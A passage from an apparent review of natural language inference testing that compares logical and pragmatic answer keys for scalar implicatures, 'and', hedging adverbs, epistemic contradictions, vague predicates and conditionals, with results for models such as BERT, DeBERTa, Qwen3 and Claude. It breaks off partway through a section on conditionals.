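Jeretič and colleagues dealt with the choice of key by using both. Their test set, IMPPRES, contains more than 25,000 sentence pairs that a program generated from templates. Part of it covers presuppositions, and the rest covers six types of scale: "some" and "all", "or" and "and", "can" and "have to", numbers, adjectives, and verbs. Each implicature item has a logical label and a pragmatic label. For "some" and "all" they are:

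| Premise | Hypothesis | Logical label | Pragmatic label |
|---|---|---|---|
| some | not all | neutral | entailment |
| not all | some | neutral | entailment |
| some | all | neutral | contradiction |
| all | some | entailment | contradiction |
| not all | none | neutral | contradiction |
| none | not all | entailment | contradiction |

The pragmatic labels describe people more convincingly in some cases than in others. Almost 90% of van Tiel's participants inferred "not all" from "some". Going from "all" to "some" is closer to Noveck's giraffe task, because the reader already knows that "all" is true and has to judge the weaker statement. Adults split on that task, but the pragmatic labels allow only one correct answer. Jeretič and colleagues took both sets of labels from linguistic theory. As Nizamani and colleagues point out, they did not check whether people draw these inferences from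 the generated sentences.

The main model in the study was BERT, a 2018 language model, trained on MNLI. It first had to pass control items, such as recognising that "all" contradicts "none", and did so almost perfectly. On the "some" and "all" items in the table, 55% of its answers fit the pragmatic labels, 36% fit the logical labels and 9% fit neither. It gave more pragmatic answers when the premise contained "some" and the hypothesis "all" than when the order was reversed, and fewer when the sentences contained negation.

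BERT's answers on the other scales matched neither answer key. It treated "or" and "and" as synonyms, each entailing the other, and did the same with "good" and "excellent". Its answers on "can" and "have to" were spread over all three labels. A model that doesn't treat "excellent" as stronger than "good" has no basis for the implicature, so these answers don't show a preference for either reading.

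Later papers describe this result in opposite ways. Nizamani and colleagues write that the model "rarely" predicted that "some" entails "not all" or derived any other scalar implicature. Halat and Atlamaz (2024), in *ImplicaTR*, cite the same study as evidence that models can reason pragmatically for some types of scale. The original abstract makes the stronger claim that BERT "reliably" treats implicatures from "some" as entailments.

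The 55% supports Halat and Atlamaz's version best, because it is too high for "rarely" and too low for "reliably". It pools all six rows of the table, and entailment is the pragmatic label in only two of them, so it isn't the rate at which BERT concluded "not all" from "some". In Jeretič and colleagues' breakdown, BERT answered pragmatically less often on "some" with "not all" than on "some" with "all". So the model was better at treating "some" and "all" as incompatible than at drawing the textbook inference, which is roughly what one would expect if it had learned that the two words contrast.

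### "And" read as "and then"

People enrich other logical words as well, for instance when they hear "if" as "if and only if". In logic, "A and B" means the same as "B and A". But "John repaired the engine and the car started" suggests that the car started after the repair, and because of it. Pedinotti, Chersoni and colleagues (2022), in *Pragmatic and Logical Inferences in NLI Systems*, wrote two labels for each of 3,470 pairs based on this kind of enrichment. They tested three models trained on MNLI, of which DeBERTa did best:

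| Hypothesis, given "A and B" | Logical label | DeBERTa's accuracy | Pragmatic label | DeBERTa's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B after A | neutral | 2% | entailment | 94% |
| B because A | neutral | 2% | entailment | 98% |
| B before A | neutral | 7% | contradiction | 51% |
| B while A | neutral | 0% | contradiction | 0% |
| B and A (events) | entailment | 100% | contradiction | 0% |
| B and A (states) | entailment | 100% | contradiction | 0% |

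DeBERTa seems to have learned that a hypothesis with the same two clauses as the premise is usually an entailment. Given "He refused to sign and he lost his job", it would typically accept that he lost the job after refusing, because he refused, and while he was refusing. On 42% of such pairs, it also accepted that the second event happened before the first. The top two rows of the table alone would suggest that DeBERTa understands "and" much as people do, and the bottom two alone that it reasons like a logician, but the full table fits neither description.

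The pragmatic key also has a problem, which appears in the bottom row. One pair there consists of "The food is super and the rooms are comfortable" and the same two clauses in reverse order. Pedinotti and colleagues explain that "and" suggests a sequence only when it joins events, so the order shouldn't matter here. They nevertheless labelled all 270 pairs of this kind as contradictions, to be consistent with always reading "and" as "and then". DeBERTa scored zero on these pairs because it gave the answer that almost any reader would give.

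Pedinotti and colleagues also asked people about a small sample of pairs, with eight participants per question. In 31 of 40 causal pairs, at least 80% agreed that the speaker was implying a cause. For "I went to a mass meeting one night and that happened", only about one in six agreed. Opinions on reversed order varied much more. Everyone thought that "I won an award at 16 for my poetry and I went to Russia" could not describe the same facts as its reversed version, but 86% saw no conflict between the two orders of "People found them practical and they came into use". DeBERTa's confidence in entailment was above 0.95 for nearly all the sampled pairs and was no higher for those that more people accepted.

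### What more thinking does to "some" and "or"

BERT and DeBERTa answer immediately. Many newer models first write out intermediate text, which their developers call thinking, and users can often control how much they write. In *Entertain, then Cancel*, Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of thinking while keeping each model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) fixed. Comparing each model with itself avoids the differences in size, training data and much else that can exist between models.

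Most of their items on logical words came from IMPPRES. In a typical one, a speaker says "Some teenagers criticize Guy", and the model has to say whether it would conclude that the speaker believes "Not all teenagers criticize Guy". "Yes" is the enriched answer and "no" the literal one. If R is the share of enriched answers, the effect of thinking is

ΔR = R(full thinking) − R(no thinking)

in percentage points. For models without an off switch, the researchers compared full thinking with an empty thinking block, or high effort with low.

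Thinking significantly reduced enriched readings of "some", "or" or both in 30 of 40 open models (models whose weights anyone can download). It increased them in four others, one model shifted only when the answers were "yes" and "no", and five showed no significant change. The table gives the changes for several models in percentage points. The three-way columns come from a separate check. Indirect answers are replies like "I wore gloves" to the question "Did you leave fingerprints?"

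| Model | "some" | "or" | "some", three-way | "or", three-way | Indirect answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −28 | −36 | −34 | −14 | +7 |
| Qwen3-32B | −51 | −47 | −38 | −20 | +3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | −31 | −25 | −1 | −1 | +3 |
| GPT-5 | −21 | −19 | −6 | −11 | +6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +9 | +2 | not run | not run | +10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +21 | +11 | −5 | −16 | +3 |

These figures are based on few items, about 30 each for "some" and "or" in the open models. Kou and colleagues repeated the test on a subset of models with 300 items per word, and the drops for Qwen3-32B were slightly larger, at 56 and 53 points.

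With thinking, models generally got better at inferences that depend on context. Most of the gains in the last column are too small to distinguish from zero, but the evidence is firmer on a larger set of indirect answers, where thinking raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 17.5 points and made none of the 14 models tested significantly worse. The losses from thinking are concentrated in words that logic textbooks define and don't extend to working out what people mean in general.

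Qwen3-8B gave more enriched readings of "some" after a little thinking, but fewer after a lot. When Kou and colleagues stopped its thinking after 128 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), enriched readings rose by 37 points compared with no thinking. They fell below the no-thinking level only when the model had more than 512 tokens. The researchers also cut the model's complete thinking texts at various points and made it answer from there. In 67% of the texts for "some", an early cut produced the enriched answer even though the final answer was literal. Kou and colleagues call this "entertain, then cancel". Qwen3-32B showed the later fall without the early rise.

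With yes-or-no answers, a model could appear to become more literal just by saying "no" more often. The three-way check removes that possibility by having the model judge whether, given the first sentence, the second must be true, may be true or false, or must be false. Of 24 models, 21 still became more literal on "some" or "or". But asking what "must be true" comes close to inviting strict logic, and Kou and colleagues acknowledge that the question is no longer about what the speaker believes. GPT-5 and the two Claude models chose the enriched answer at most 9% of the time in this format, with or without much thinking. The results are good evidence that a bias towards "no" doesn't explain the shift, but they only weakly indicate how the models would interpret a speaker.

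The same check shows that much of the apparent rise in Claude Sonnet 4.6's enriched answers comes from a growing preference for "yes". With thinking, its enriched answers rose by 21 points in the yes-or-no format but fell in the three-way format. Thinking also made it say "yes" more often when the researchers removed the speaker's sentence. When they reworded the question so that "no" was the enriched answer, its enriched answers fell by 13 points. DeepSeek-V4 could be a real exception, since the enriched reading of "some" rose by 9 points in the Pro version and 17 in the smaller Flash version, but Kou and colleagues tested both only with yes-or-no answers.

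Some of the items are questionable for the reason already given about IMPPRES. In one prompt in the paper's appendix, the speaker says "All teenagers criticize Guy", and the question is whether the speaker believes that "Some teenagers criticize Guy" is false. Under the pragmatic label, the enriched answer is "yes". Few people seem likely to give that answer, and the model sensibly answered "no" after thinking. In Qwen3.8-27B, a newer model, thinking lowered the rate of enriched answers by 60 points on pairs with negation in both sentences and raised it by 56 points on pairs with negation only in the first. An average over such different items is an unreliable measure of how a model reads "some".

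Kou and colleagues planned to compare the models' rates with human rates for each word pair but did not. The nearest comparison uses sentences like "Some elephants are mammals." When asked whether such a sentence was a good way to describe the facts, Qwen3-8B gave the literal answer 97% of the time, even without thinking. In the human studies the researchers cite, between 54% and 100% of adults reject these sentences. Bott and Noveck's participants also gave fewer enriched answers under a short deadline, whereas most of these models give fewer when they have plenty of time.

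### The same shift under two keys

The Qwen3-8B results show how much the score depends on the answer key. Each "some" item had two possible answers, so the score under one key is 100% minus the score under the other. The scores below come from stopping the model's thinking at different points.

| Thinking before the answer | Score under the pragmatic key | Score under the logical key |
|---|---|---|
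| none | 36% | 64% |
| 128 tokens | 52% | 48% |
| complete | 1% | 99% |

When answers are scored with the logical key, complete thinking improves the model's reasoning from mediocre to nearly perfect. The same change counts under the pragmatic key as the loss of an ability the model had partly shown before.

Neither column measures how closely a model's answers match people's. That would require knowing how often people give the enriched answer on the same items. The available figures come from other tasks and range from about 59% (Noveck's adults) to almost 90% (van Tiel's participants). The 128-token answers are the closest to both figures. If the human rate were 59%, a model that always gave the enriched answer would get a perfect pragmatic score but be much further from people than a model that gave it 52% of the time.

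"Wipes out an ability" is probably too strong. Kou and colleagues tried starting the model's thinking with a sentence about what the speaker intends to convey. Qwen3-32B then gave the enriched reading of "some" 29% of the time, compared with 15% under ordinary thinking and 10% with a neutral sentence of the same length. A model that had lost the inference would not recover part of it so easily. More likely, the model treats the question as one about strict entailment, as some human annotators do. Training also affects how often models read "some" literally. In the OLMo-3 model family, 76% of the base model's readings were enriched, and this fell to 40% after training on examples of written-out reasoning. The rate was 78% when the same base model was instead trained on maths problems by trial and error.

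A perfect score under the pragmatic key can be a sign that a model doesn't interpret language as people do. Cho (2026), in *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested small models from the Flan-T5 and Qwen2 families on 60 word pairs, with 100 sentences for each pair. The enriched reading counted as correct for every pair, including "warm" and "hot", even though people infer "not hot" from "warm" much less reliably than they infer "not all" from "some". Cho therefore examined both each model's overall accuracy and whether its answers varied across the pairs, as people's do.

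Some combinations of model and prompt produced a gradual decline from strong pairs to weak ones. But when the Qwen2 models had to choose between the enriched and the literal conclusion, several chose the enriched one close to 100% of the time, with no variation across pairs. This is clearly not how people respond, since it treats "good" the same as "some". It may not reflect how the models interpret the sentences either, because the enriched conclusion is always option 1 in the prompts Cho describes, and a model that simply preferred the answer "1" would get the same result. Cho also found that the models' answers correlated only weakly with the probabilities they assigned to the sentences themselves.

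Varying what the speaker knows is a better way to tell a reader who interprets "some" as people do from one who applies a fixed rule. Kou and colleagues wrote short scenarios in which the speaker had checked either all of the objects or only some of them before saying "some". A panel of at least five annotators discussed 24 of the scenarios and agreed that "some" was misleading in all 12 where the speaker had checked everything, and fine in all 12 where the speaker had not. Step 5 of the derivation holds in the first 12 and fails in the other 12, so a model that always infers "not all" will do no better on them than one that never does.

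Most of the models answered almost the same way whether or not the speaker had checked everything. With thinking, Qwen3-32B's rate of enriched answers was only 4 points higher when the speaker had. For gpt-oss-120b, the difference was 84 points at low effort but 63 at high effort. Here the extra thinking does seem to make the model's reading less human-like, because the scenario determines which answer is right.

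## How should hedged statements and apparent contradictions be labelled?

Adding "allegedly" or "probably" to a sentence commits the writer to less, so two statements that would otherwise contradict each other may be compatible when one is hedged. In the hedged contradiction "He allegedly left" and "He did not leave", for example, both statements can be true of the same man.

Other sentences seem contradictory for different reasons. The table labels four kinds of case under the logical definition and under the working definition of Dagan and colleagues. In their definition, a text entails a hypothesis if a reader would conclude from the text that the hypothesis is most likely true. This covers only entailment, so the last column extends it by counting a pair as a contradiction if a reader would conclude that the hypothesis is most likely false.

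| Premise | Hypothesis | Logical label | Working label |
|---|---|---|---|
| He allegedly left | He did not leave | neutral | neutral |
| He probably left | He did not leave | neutral | contradiction |
| Even though she had homework, she helped | She did not help | contradiction | contradiction |
| Even though she had homework, she helped | Her homework was a reason not to help | neutral | entailment |
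| It is raining | It might not be raining | depends on the theory of "might" | usually contradiction |
| He is and isn't tall | He is of middling height | none in classical logic | entailment |

### Reports, hedges and concessions

"He allegedly left" is true if somebody claimed that he left. That claim may be true or false, so both "He left" and "He did not leave" are logically neutral. The working definition normally gives the same label, because a reader who knows only of the allegation can't tell which is more likely.

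"He probably left" is still logically neutral towards both "He left" and "He did not leave", since probable things sometimes fail to happen. But a reader who trusts the writer will conclude that he most likely left, so the working definition favours entailment for "He left" and contradiction for "He did not leave".

How firmly it does so depends on the threshold. Let P(h | p) be the probability a reader gives the hypothesis after reading the premise, and let θ be the lowest probability that counts as entailment:

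entailment if P(h | p) ≥ θ

Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, take "probably" to mean a probability of at least 0.5. The standard "most likely true" is not much stricter. However, the 2005 guidelines told annotators to accept inferences that were "very probable", and if that means 0.9, the label for "He probably left" returns to neutral.

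"He probably left" also carries the implicature that the speaker isn't certain. This concerns the speaker's confidence, not whether the man left, so counting it in a pragmatic key still gives no reason to label "He left" a contradiction.

A concession such as "Even though she had homework, she helped" asserts both facts without a hedge, and "even though" adds that homework might have been expected to stop her. The premise contradicts "She did not help" under either definition. The definitions disagree only about "Her homework was a reason not to help". Any ordinary reader would accept that statement, but a strict logical key does not count it as an entailment if the contrast is a conventional implicature, like that of "but". A system that labelled the two halves of the concession contradictory would be treating a surprising combination of facts as an impossible one.

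### "It is raining and it might not be raining"

Yalcin (2007), in *Epistemic Modals*, calls sentences like "It is raining and it might not be raining" epistemic contradictions. They sound wrong, yet both halves could be true at once, since it can be raining while someone's evidence leaves open that it isn't.

Assertion alone can't explain why "It is raining and it might not be raining" is odd, because Yalcin finds even a request to suppose this barely intelligible. By contrast, anyone can suppose that it is raining and that they don't know it, although "It is raining and I do not know that it is raining" is odd to assert because people normally present themselves as knowing what they assert.

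Declaring the two halves incompatible causes a worse problem. Suppose that "It is not raining" and "It might be raining" could never both be true. Then whenever "It might be raining" was true, "It is not raining" would be false. "It might be raining" would therefore entail "It is raining", which is absurd.

Yalcin's way out is to evaluate the halves against different things. Let w be the actual situation and s the set of situations that some body of information leaves open:

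- "It is raining" is true if it is raining in w;
- "It might not be raining" is true if it is dry in at least one member of s.

"It is raining" and "It might not be raining" are both true if situation w is rainy and the set s contains both w and a dry situation. So if consequence means preserving truth, the pair is neutral. Yalcin also defines a consequence relation based on what a body of information accepts. The set s accepts "It is raining" only if every situation in it is rainy, and "It might not be raining" only if at least one is dry. No set can meet both conditions, so the pair is a contradiction under this relation. Annotators told to "label by logic" would still need to know which relation to use.

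Under the working definition, the label is contradiction if the reader simply takes the premise as given. But the definition also lets readers draw conclusions they aren't certain of. *Believing Epistemic Contradictions* describes a burglar, Ari, who believes that a house is empty and also believes there is some possibility that someone is inside. Ari can coherently hold both beliefs, yet it seems incoherent to believe that the house is empty and might not be. Similarly, a reader of the news story about the cardinal at Guadalajara airport concludes that he died in 1993 but, if pressed, grants that he might not have. The story can therefore support both hypotheses under the working definition, even though no one would join them with "and".

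The label also depends on who is speaking. If someone at a window says "It is raining" and a colleague in a windowless room says "It might not be raining", both may be right, and neutral seems the best label. Yalcin notes that even for a single sentence with "might", it is hard to say whether what matters is the speaker's knowledge or that of everyone in the conversation, and whether nearby evidence that no one has looked at yet also counts.

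### "He is and isn't tall"

In classical logic, "He is and isn't tall" is false whatever the man's height. Such a premise entails every hypothesis, so the exact definitions of the three labels exclude it. But people seem to use the sentence to describe someone of medium height.

Ripley (2011), in *Contradictions at the borders*, tested sentences of this form on 149 students at the University of North Carolina. A slide showed seven pairs of a circle and a square, with the circle far from the square in the top pair and touching it in the bottom one. Each student rated one sentence for all seven pairs, from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree). There were four versions:

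- "The circle is near the square and it isn't near the square";
- "The circle both is and isn't near the square";
- "The circle neither is near the square nor isn't near the square";
- "The circle neither is nor isn't near the square".

Average agreement was highest for the third pair from the top, at 4.1, barely above the midpoint. That average understates how strongly individual students agreed, because they differed about which pair was the borderline case. Most rated at least one pair 6 or 7, and the most common highest rating was 7. For 76 of the students, agreement peaked somewhere in the middle. Only 14 gave every pair a 1, as would be expected of someone who thinks contradictions are never even slightly true.

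One explanation is that "near" changes its meaning partway through the sentence, so that the circle is near by one standard and not near by another. This is less plausible because agreement also peaked at middle distances for the shorter versions, which contain "near the square" only once. Alxatib and Pelletier (2011), in *The Psychology of Vagueness*, likewise found that people agreed with apparent contradictions about borderline cases, though Ripley points out that they did not measure how strongly people agreed.

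Whether such people have made a logical mistake depends on the theory of vagueness. Alxatib and Pelletier illustrate two theories with three possible cut-offs for "tall": 177, 180 and 182 cm. A man of 179 cm is tall only by the lowest cut-off. On the supervaluation theory, a sentence is true only if it is true by every cut-off, so neither "He is tall" nor "He is not tall" is true. On the subvaluation theory, a sentence is true if it is true by at least one cut-off, so both are true. The two sentences therefore contradict each other on the first theory but are compatible on the second. Joined by "and", they are not true on either theory, because no single cut-off makes both halves true.

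Ripley has defended a third approach, which gives borderline sentences a value of 0.5 and counts that value as both true and false. Two sentences joined by "and" take the lower of their two values, so "He is tall and he isn't tall" also gets 0.5 and counts as true. Fuzzy logic uses the same arithmetic, but there 0.5 means half true.

The neutral label doesn't suit these cases well. It normally means that the premise leaves something out, but Ripley's students could see exactly where the circle was. They lacked a rule for applying the word. Alxatib and Pelletier warn that adding an answer option for such cases creates its own problem, because people may then reinterpret the other options. Given an option between "true" and "false", they might answer "true" to "he is tall" only for a giant, and choose the middle option for someone who is merely tall.

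Misra and Rayz (2021), in *Finding Fuzziness in Neural Network Models of Language Processing*, avoided choosing a correct label for vague words. They gave a RoBERTa model trained on MNLI premises such as "It is 70 degrees in the living room" and compared the entailment probabilities it assigned to different hypotheses. It gave 0.93 to "cool", 0.90 to "warm" and 0.71 to "hot", but only 0.002 to "cold". The high scores for both "cool" and "warm" somewhat resemble the students' tolerance of borderline contradictions. However, people would probably not call 70 degrees Fahrenheit hot, and at 50 degrees Celsius the model leaned more towards "cold" than "hot".

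### Nine adverbs with one label

Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2023) tested hedges on a larger scale in *Simple Linguistic Inferences of Large Language Models (LLMs)*. They wrote 100 pairs in which the hypothesis repeats the premise without its adverb, such as "These persons were allegedly inhabiting the home" and "These persons were inhabiting the home". They put each of nine adverbs into every pair, which gave 900 items, all labelled neutral. The adverbs were "allegedly", "hopefully", "possibly", "presumably", "probably", "purportedly", "reportedly", "seemingly" and "supposedly".

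Three people labelled each of 100 sampled items, and the majority chose neutral every time. The models did much worse:

| Model | "true" | neutral | "false" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) | 78% | 5% | 18% |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| ChatGPT (March 2023) | 80% | 9% | 11% |
| ChatGPT (June 2023) | 34% | 19% | 47% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 61% | 38% | 1% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 30% | 70% | 0% |

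All of these models are long out of date, but the answer key still matters. Under the "most likely true" definition, "probably" and "presumably" favour entailment. "Reportedly" and "seemingly" could too, for a reader who trusts the report or the appearance. The other five give little reason to believe the hypothesis. "Hopefully" expresses a wish, "possibly" means only that something could be true, and writers use the remaining three to report a claim without endorsing it.

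GPT-3.5 made many errors even if "true" is accepted for the four arguable adverbs. It answered "true" to 698 of the 900 items, but only 400 contain those adverbs, so at least 298 of its "true" answers were to items like the one with "allegedly". It also answered "false" 160 times, which neither definition supports. The better GPT-4 version is harder to judge. Basmov and colleagues tested it on a sample of 100 items, about 44 of which should contain an arguable adverb, and it answered "true" to 30. Their results pool the nine adverbs, so those 30 answers could be careless errors or a consistent use of the working definition.

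The annotators' agreement shows that people notice the adverb and don't treat "He probably left" as equivalent to "He left", but not that they would doubt he had left. The only choices were true, false and neutral, and the prompt for the OpenAI models explained neutral as "you can't tell if it's true or false". Someone who thinks the man has very likely gone can still pick neutral. The same person would presumably put "probably" well above the middle of the slider that Pavlick and Kwiatkowski used, and "allegedly" close to the middle.

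People seem to apply a stricter standard when the text states the uncertainty. They accept that the cardinal died in 1993 because nothing in the story suggests otherwise. But "probably" raises the possibility that the man stayed, and answering "true" would mean ignoring a word the writer chose to include. So the agreement supports labelling this question neutral, but it isn't evidence that people always distinguish likely conclusions from certain ones.

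Another weakness of a test with the same correct answer throughout is that a system can get full marks by always giving that answer. When Basmov and colleagues told the March version of ChatGPT to think step by step, its score on the adverbs rose from 9% to 47%. But on pairs such as a princess giving birth and someone giving birth, where the answer is clearly "true", the same instruction lowered its score from 53% to 7%. The instruction had mostly made the model more likely to answer "neutral".

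Models can also accept fewer inferences than people do. In *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information*, De Santis, Bonetti and colleagues (2026) had Mistral Large 2 and GPT-4o mini list what 30 sentences imply and then check their own inferences. University students judged the results for 15 sentences about social situations, and paid online workers judged those for 15 shorter, more factual sentences. On the social sentences, Mistral rejected about 22% of its candidate inferences and the students rejected 7%. On the factual sentences, Mistral rejected 15% and the workers rejected 11%, which is too close to count as a difference.

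People were stricter about the factual sentences, rejecting 14.9% of GPT-4o mini's inferences about them, compared with 1.5% for the social sentences. De Santis and colleagues suggest that a short factual sentence gives less support for guesses about what else is true, though they acknowledge that the two groups of people may also have differed. The models' strictness isn't fixed either, because the prompts included examples of inferences to keep and to discard.

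### How far is the speaker committed?

A speaker can hedge a claim without using an adverb by putting it inside another clause, as in "I think he left" or "I don't think he left". The CommitmentBank, which Marie-Catherine de Marneffe, Mandy Simons and Judith Tonhauser released in 2019, records how people interpret such sentences. Its passages come from newspapers, fiction and conversation. Each has a verb like "think" or "know" that introduces a clause, in a sentence that is negated, a question, a conditional or qualified by a word such as "might". At least eight people rated how committed the speaker of each passage is to the truth of the clause, from −3 (certain it is false) through 0 (not certain either way) to +3 (certain it is true).

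This scale handles some sentences that the logical definition handles poorly. Taken literally, "I don't think he left" reports only the absence of a belief, which makes "He left" neutral. In practice, the speaker nearly always means "He didn't leave." Raters can record this as a negative number without deciding whether it counts as a contradiction.

Before their work on disagreement, Jiang and de Marneffe (2019) turned the ratings back into NLI labels in *Evaluating BERT for natural language inference*. An item became an entailment if at least 80% of its ratings were between 1 and 3, a contradiction if at least 80% were between −3 and −1, and neutral if at least 80% were exactly 0. They dropped the other items. This left 251 entailments, 268 contradictions and only 37 neutral items, probably because people rarely agree on exactly 0.

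These cutoffs also conflict with Basmov and colleagues' labels. A speaker who says "He probably left" seems committed to "He left" at +1 or higher, and if most raters agreed, the pair would be labelled entailment. Basmov and colleagues label it neutral. Both labels would have strong human agreement because the two groups of annotators answered different questions.

Jiang and de Marneffe's best BERT model, trained on MNLI and then on these items, got 91% of the test items right, with an F1 score of 85. People scored 96 on F1. To find out what the model had learned, the researchers compared it with five simple rules:

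- a clause under a word like "might" or "perhaps" is an entailment;
- a clause after "I don't think", "I don't know" or "I don't believe" is a contradiction;
- a clause after a verb like "know" or "notice", which takes its truth for granted, is an entailment;
- any other clause under negation is a contradiction;
- everything else is neutral.

The rules alone reached an F1 score of 71, although they don't take into account what the passage is about. BERT's predictions matched theirs on 80% of the items. BERT scored 89 on the 203 items that the rules got right but 69 on the 47 that they got wrong, where a reader has to use the context.

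In one of those 47, a narrator who is not human describes people who "pretend I'm someone called Franz Kafka" and adds, "Maybe they really thought I was Franz Kafka." Readers can tell that the narrator isn't Kafka. BERT labelled "he was Franz Kafka" an entailment, which matches the rule about "maybe", but it apparently hadn't learned the rules themselves. Jiang and de Marneffe couldn't recover information about the type of verb from the trained model's internal representations, and they concluded that the model relied on other statistical cues. The exact gap is uncertain with only 47 items, but a model could clearly score high without much of the reasoning the test was meant to measure.

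### Probability words and the wording of the question

Hasan and colleagues avoid the dispute over "probably" by specifying in the question how strong the conclusion is. One example says that Savir is probably going to be at a party, then asks either whether it is certain that he will be there or whether he might be. The correct answer is no to the first question and yes to the second, wherever one sets the threshold for entailment. Their benchmark, from July 2026, has 14,320 such prompts covering ten valid patterns of inference and three invalid ones.

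Many models simply prefer one answer. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, was right 55% of the time because it said "yes" to almost everything. Hasan and colleagues therefore score each model by the lower of two accuracies:

floor = min(accuracy when "yes" is correct, accuracy when "no" is correct)

A model that always answers "yes" scores 0, and random guessing scores 0.5. Only 9 of 29 models scored above 0.5, led by Gemma 4 31B at 0.68 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 0.64. The researchers turned off written-out reasoning where they could, so these scores are for immediate answers.

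The weakest models' low scores are convincing, because a model that accepts every conclusion will also accept that something probable is certain. Some other items have the same problem as "some" and "all". One pattern goes from "Savir must be at the party" to "It is probable that Savir will be at the party". The conclusion is true but oddly weak, like saying that some giraffes have long necks, and a person might well reject it. Hasan and colleagues include this pattern in a core set of inferences they consider beyond dispute, but they didn't test people, so no one knows how many would answer "yes".

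Another pattern relies on the rule that two things can each be probable without being probable together. This is correct when the two things are different guests coming to a party. But some prompts state that Savir will probably attend an event and will probably give a presentation, then ask whether he will probably do both. If the presentation is at the event, he can hardly give it without attending, so the sensible answer is "yes", but the answer key has "no". Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with the key 96% of the time for two guests and 56% for one guest with two activities.

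Negated questions lowered the scores most. Hasan and colleagues compared "Is it incorrect that…?" and "Is it invalid to conclude that…?" with "Is it not correct that…?" and "Is it not valid to conclude that…?". Under the answer key, the two styles are equivalent, but average accuracy was 52% with "incorrect" or "invalid" and 34% with "not". The researchers acknowledge that the "not" version can sound like a request for agreement. Most English speakers would answer "yes" to "Is it not correct that Savir might be there?" to mean that he might, but that answer is wrong under the key.

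Since each question has two possible answers, it is easy to work out what the models would have scored if "yes" had counted as agreement:

| Model | "incorrect" or "invalid" | "not", official key | "not", "yes" as agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 78% | 14% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 18% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78% | 21% | 79% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 92% | 37% | 63% |

The apparent collapse disappears for the first three models, which seem to have followed the inference about as well as before and taken the question as a person would. Neither explanation fits Gemma 4 31B as well.

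The main scores include one negated question, "Does it not follow that…?", which lowers the floors of the strongest models. On questions without negation, the floor rises to 0.98 for Gemma 4 31B and 0.87 for Claude Opus 4.7, but stays at 0.65 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Even then, only 10 of the 29 models have floors above 0.5.

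## Do people and models read "if" as logic does?

Elementary logic uses a truth table to define "if" as the material conditional, p → q, where p is the if-clause and q is the main clause.

| p | q | p → q |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | true |
| true | false | false |
| false | true | true |
| false | false | true |

Suppose Mary says "If Paul mows the lawn, he will get €50", and Paul doesn't mow it. The bottom two rows apply, so Mary's sentence is true whether or not Paul gets the money. "Paul got €50" is therefore neutral in a logical key, but most people would say he didn't get it.

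Holliday, Mandelkern and Zhang (2024) report in *Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models* that philosophers, linguists and logicians almost universally reject the material conditional's truth table as an account of ordinary "if". One reason the paper gives is that the table would make "No student will fail if she studies hard" entail that every student will study hard. Under the table, "she will fail if she studies hard" is false only of a student who studies hard and doesn't fail, so if it is false of every student, they all study hard.

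The table also gets probabilities wrong. The chance that a fair coin lands heads if someone flips it is 50%, however unlikely the flip is. But the material conditional is true whenever nobody flips the coin, so with a 10% chance of a flip its probability would be

1 − (0.1 × 0.5) = 95%

The most popular alternative takes "if p, then q" to mean that q is true in every situation, within some range, where p is true. On this account too, a conditional whose if-clause is false doesn't settle whether the main clause is true. The neutral label for Paul's €50 therefore doesn't depend on the table, though other labels do.

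### Lawns, pizza and socks

People depart from the neutral label in two opposite directions. Given "if p, q" and "not p", the label for q depends on how the reader takes "if":

| Reading | Example | Label for the main clause |
|---|---|---|
| literal | either sentence below, taken strictly | neutral |
| "if and only if" | If you mow the lawn, I'll give you $5 | contradiction |
| biscuit | If you're hungry, there's pizza in the oven | entailment |

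Michael Geis and Arnold Zwicky described the "if and only if" reading in 1971, using the lawn example, and linguists call it conditional perfection. According to *Semantics Processing of Conditional Connectives*, the hearer adds a second conditional, that not mowing means no money, and the two together mean "if and only if". A speaker can cancel the addition, and *Processing Attenuating NPIs in Indicative and Counterfactual Conditionals* gives the example of someone who promises $5 for mowing the lawn and then $5 for cleaning the garage too. The same paper notes that some conditionals, such as "If you drink coffee, your heart rate may go up", resist perfection because everyone knows that other things raise the heart rate.

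Perfection therefore looks like the implicature from "some" to "not all", but Ira Noveck and colleagues dispute this. They argue that if perfection enriched the literal meaning, it should take extra time or appear later in childhood, and that the evidence suggests the opposite. The dispute matters less for an answer key, since a pragmatic key is based on what readers normally conclude, however quickly they conclude it.

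Biscuit conditionals get their name from an example by the philosopher J. L. Austin about biscuits on a sideboard. The listener concludes that there is pizza whether or not anyone is hungry. This follows if hunger has no bearing on what is in the oven:

1. The speaker rules out the case in which you are hungry and there is no pizza.
2. The speaker thinks you may be hungry.
3. Your hunger gives no information about the oven, so if the speaker thought there might be no pizza, the speaker would also have to allow that you might be hungry with no pizza.
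4. Step 1 excludes that, so the speaker believes there is pizza.

Step 3 depends on knowing about ovens and appetites, just as perfection depends on knowing what people pay for. Both sentences use the same word "if", so a reader who always treats it the same way will misread one of them.

Some conditionals sound odd because their two halves are unrelated. The truth table makes "If Mark is wearing socks, then his TV will be working" true whenever the TV works, so an answer key based on the material conditional would treat it as entailed by "Mark's TV is working." Few people would accept that inference without wondering how the socks are relevant.

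### What 313 people and 25 models answered

In *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models*, Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026) tested 313 people and 25 models on perfection and biscuit readings in Catalan, English, Italian and Spanish. Each item gave a short context and a conditional, followed by a question about the main clause. In a perfection item, Paul hasn't mowed the lawn, and Mary had said that he would get €50 if he did. The question is whether, based on what Mary says, Paul got €50. In a biscuit item, John isn't hungry, and Mary says "If John is hungry, there is pizza in the oven". The question is whether there is pizza in the oven.

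The expected answers to these critical items were "no" for standard conditionals like the first and "yes" for biscuit conditionals like the second. In the control items, the if-clause was true and the context determined whether the main clause was true.

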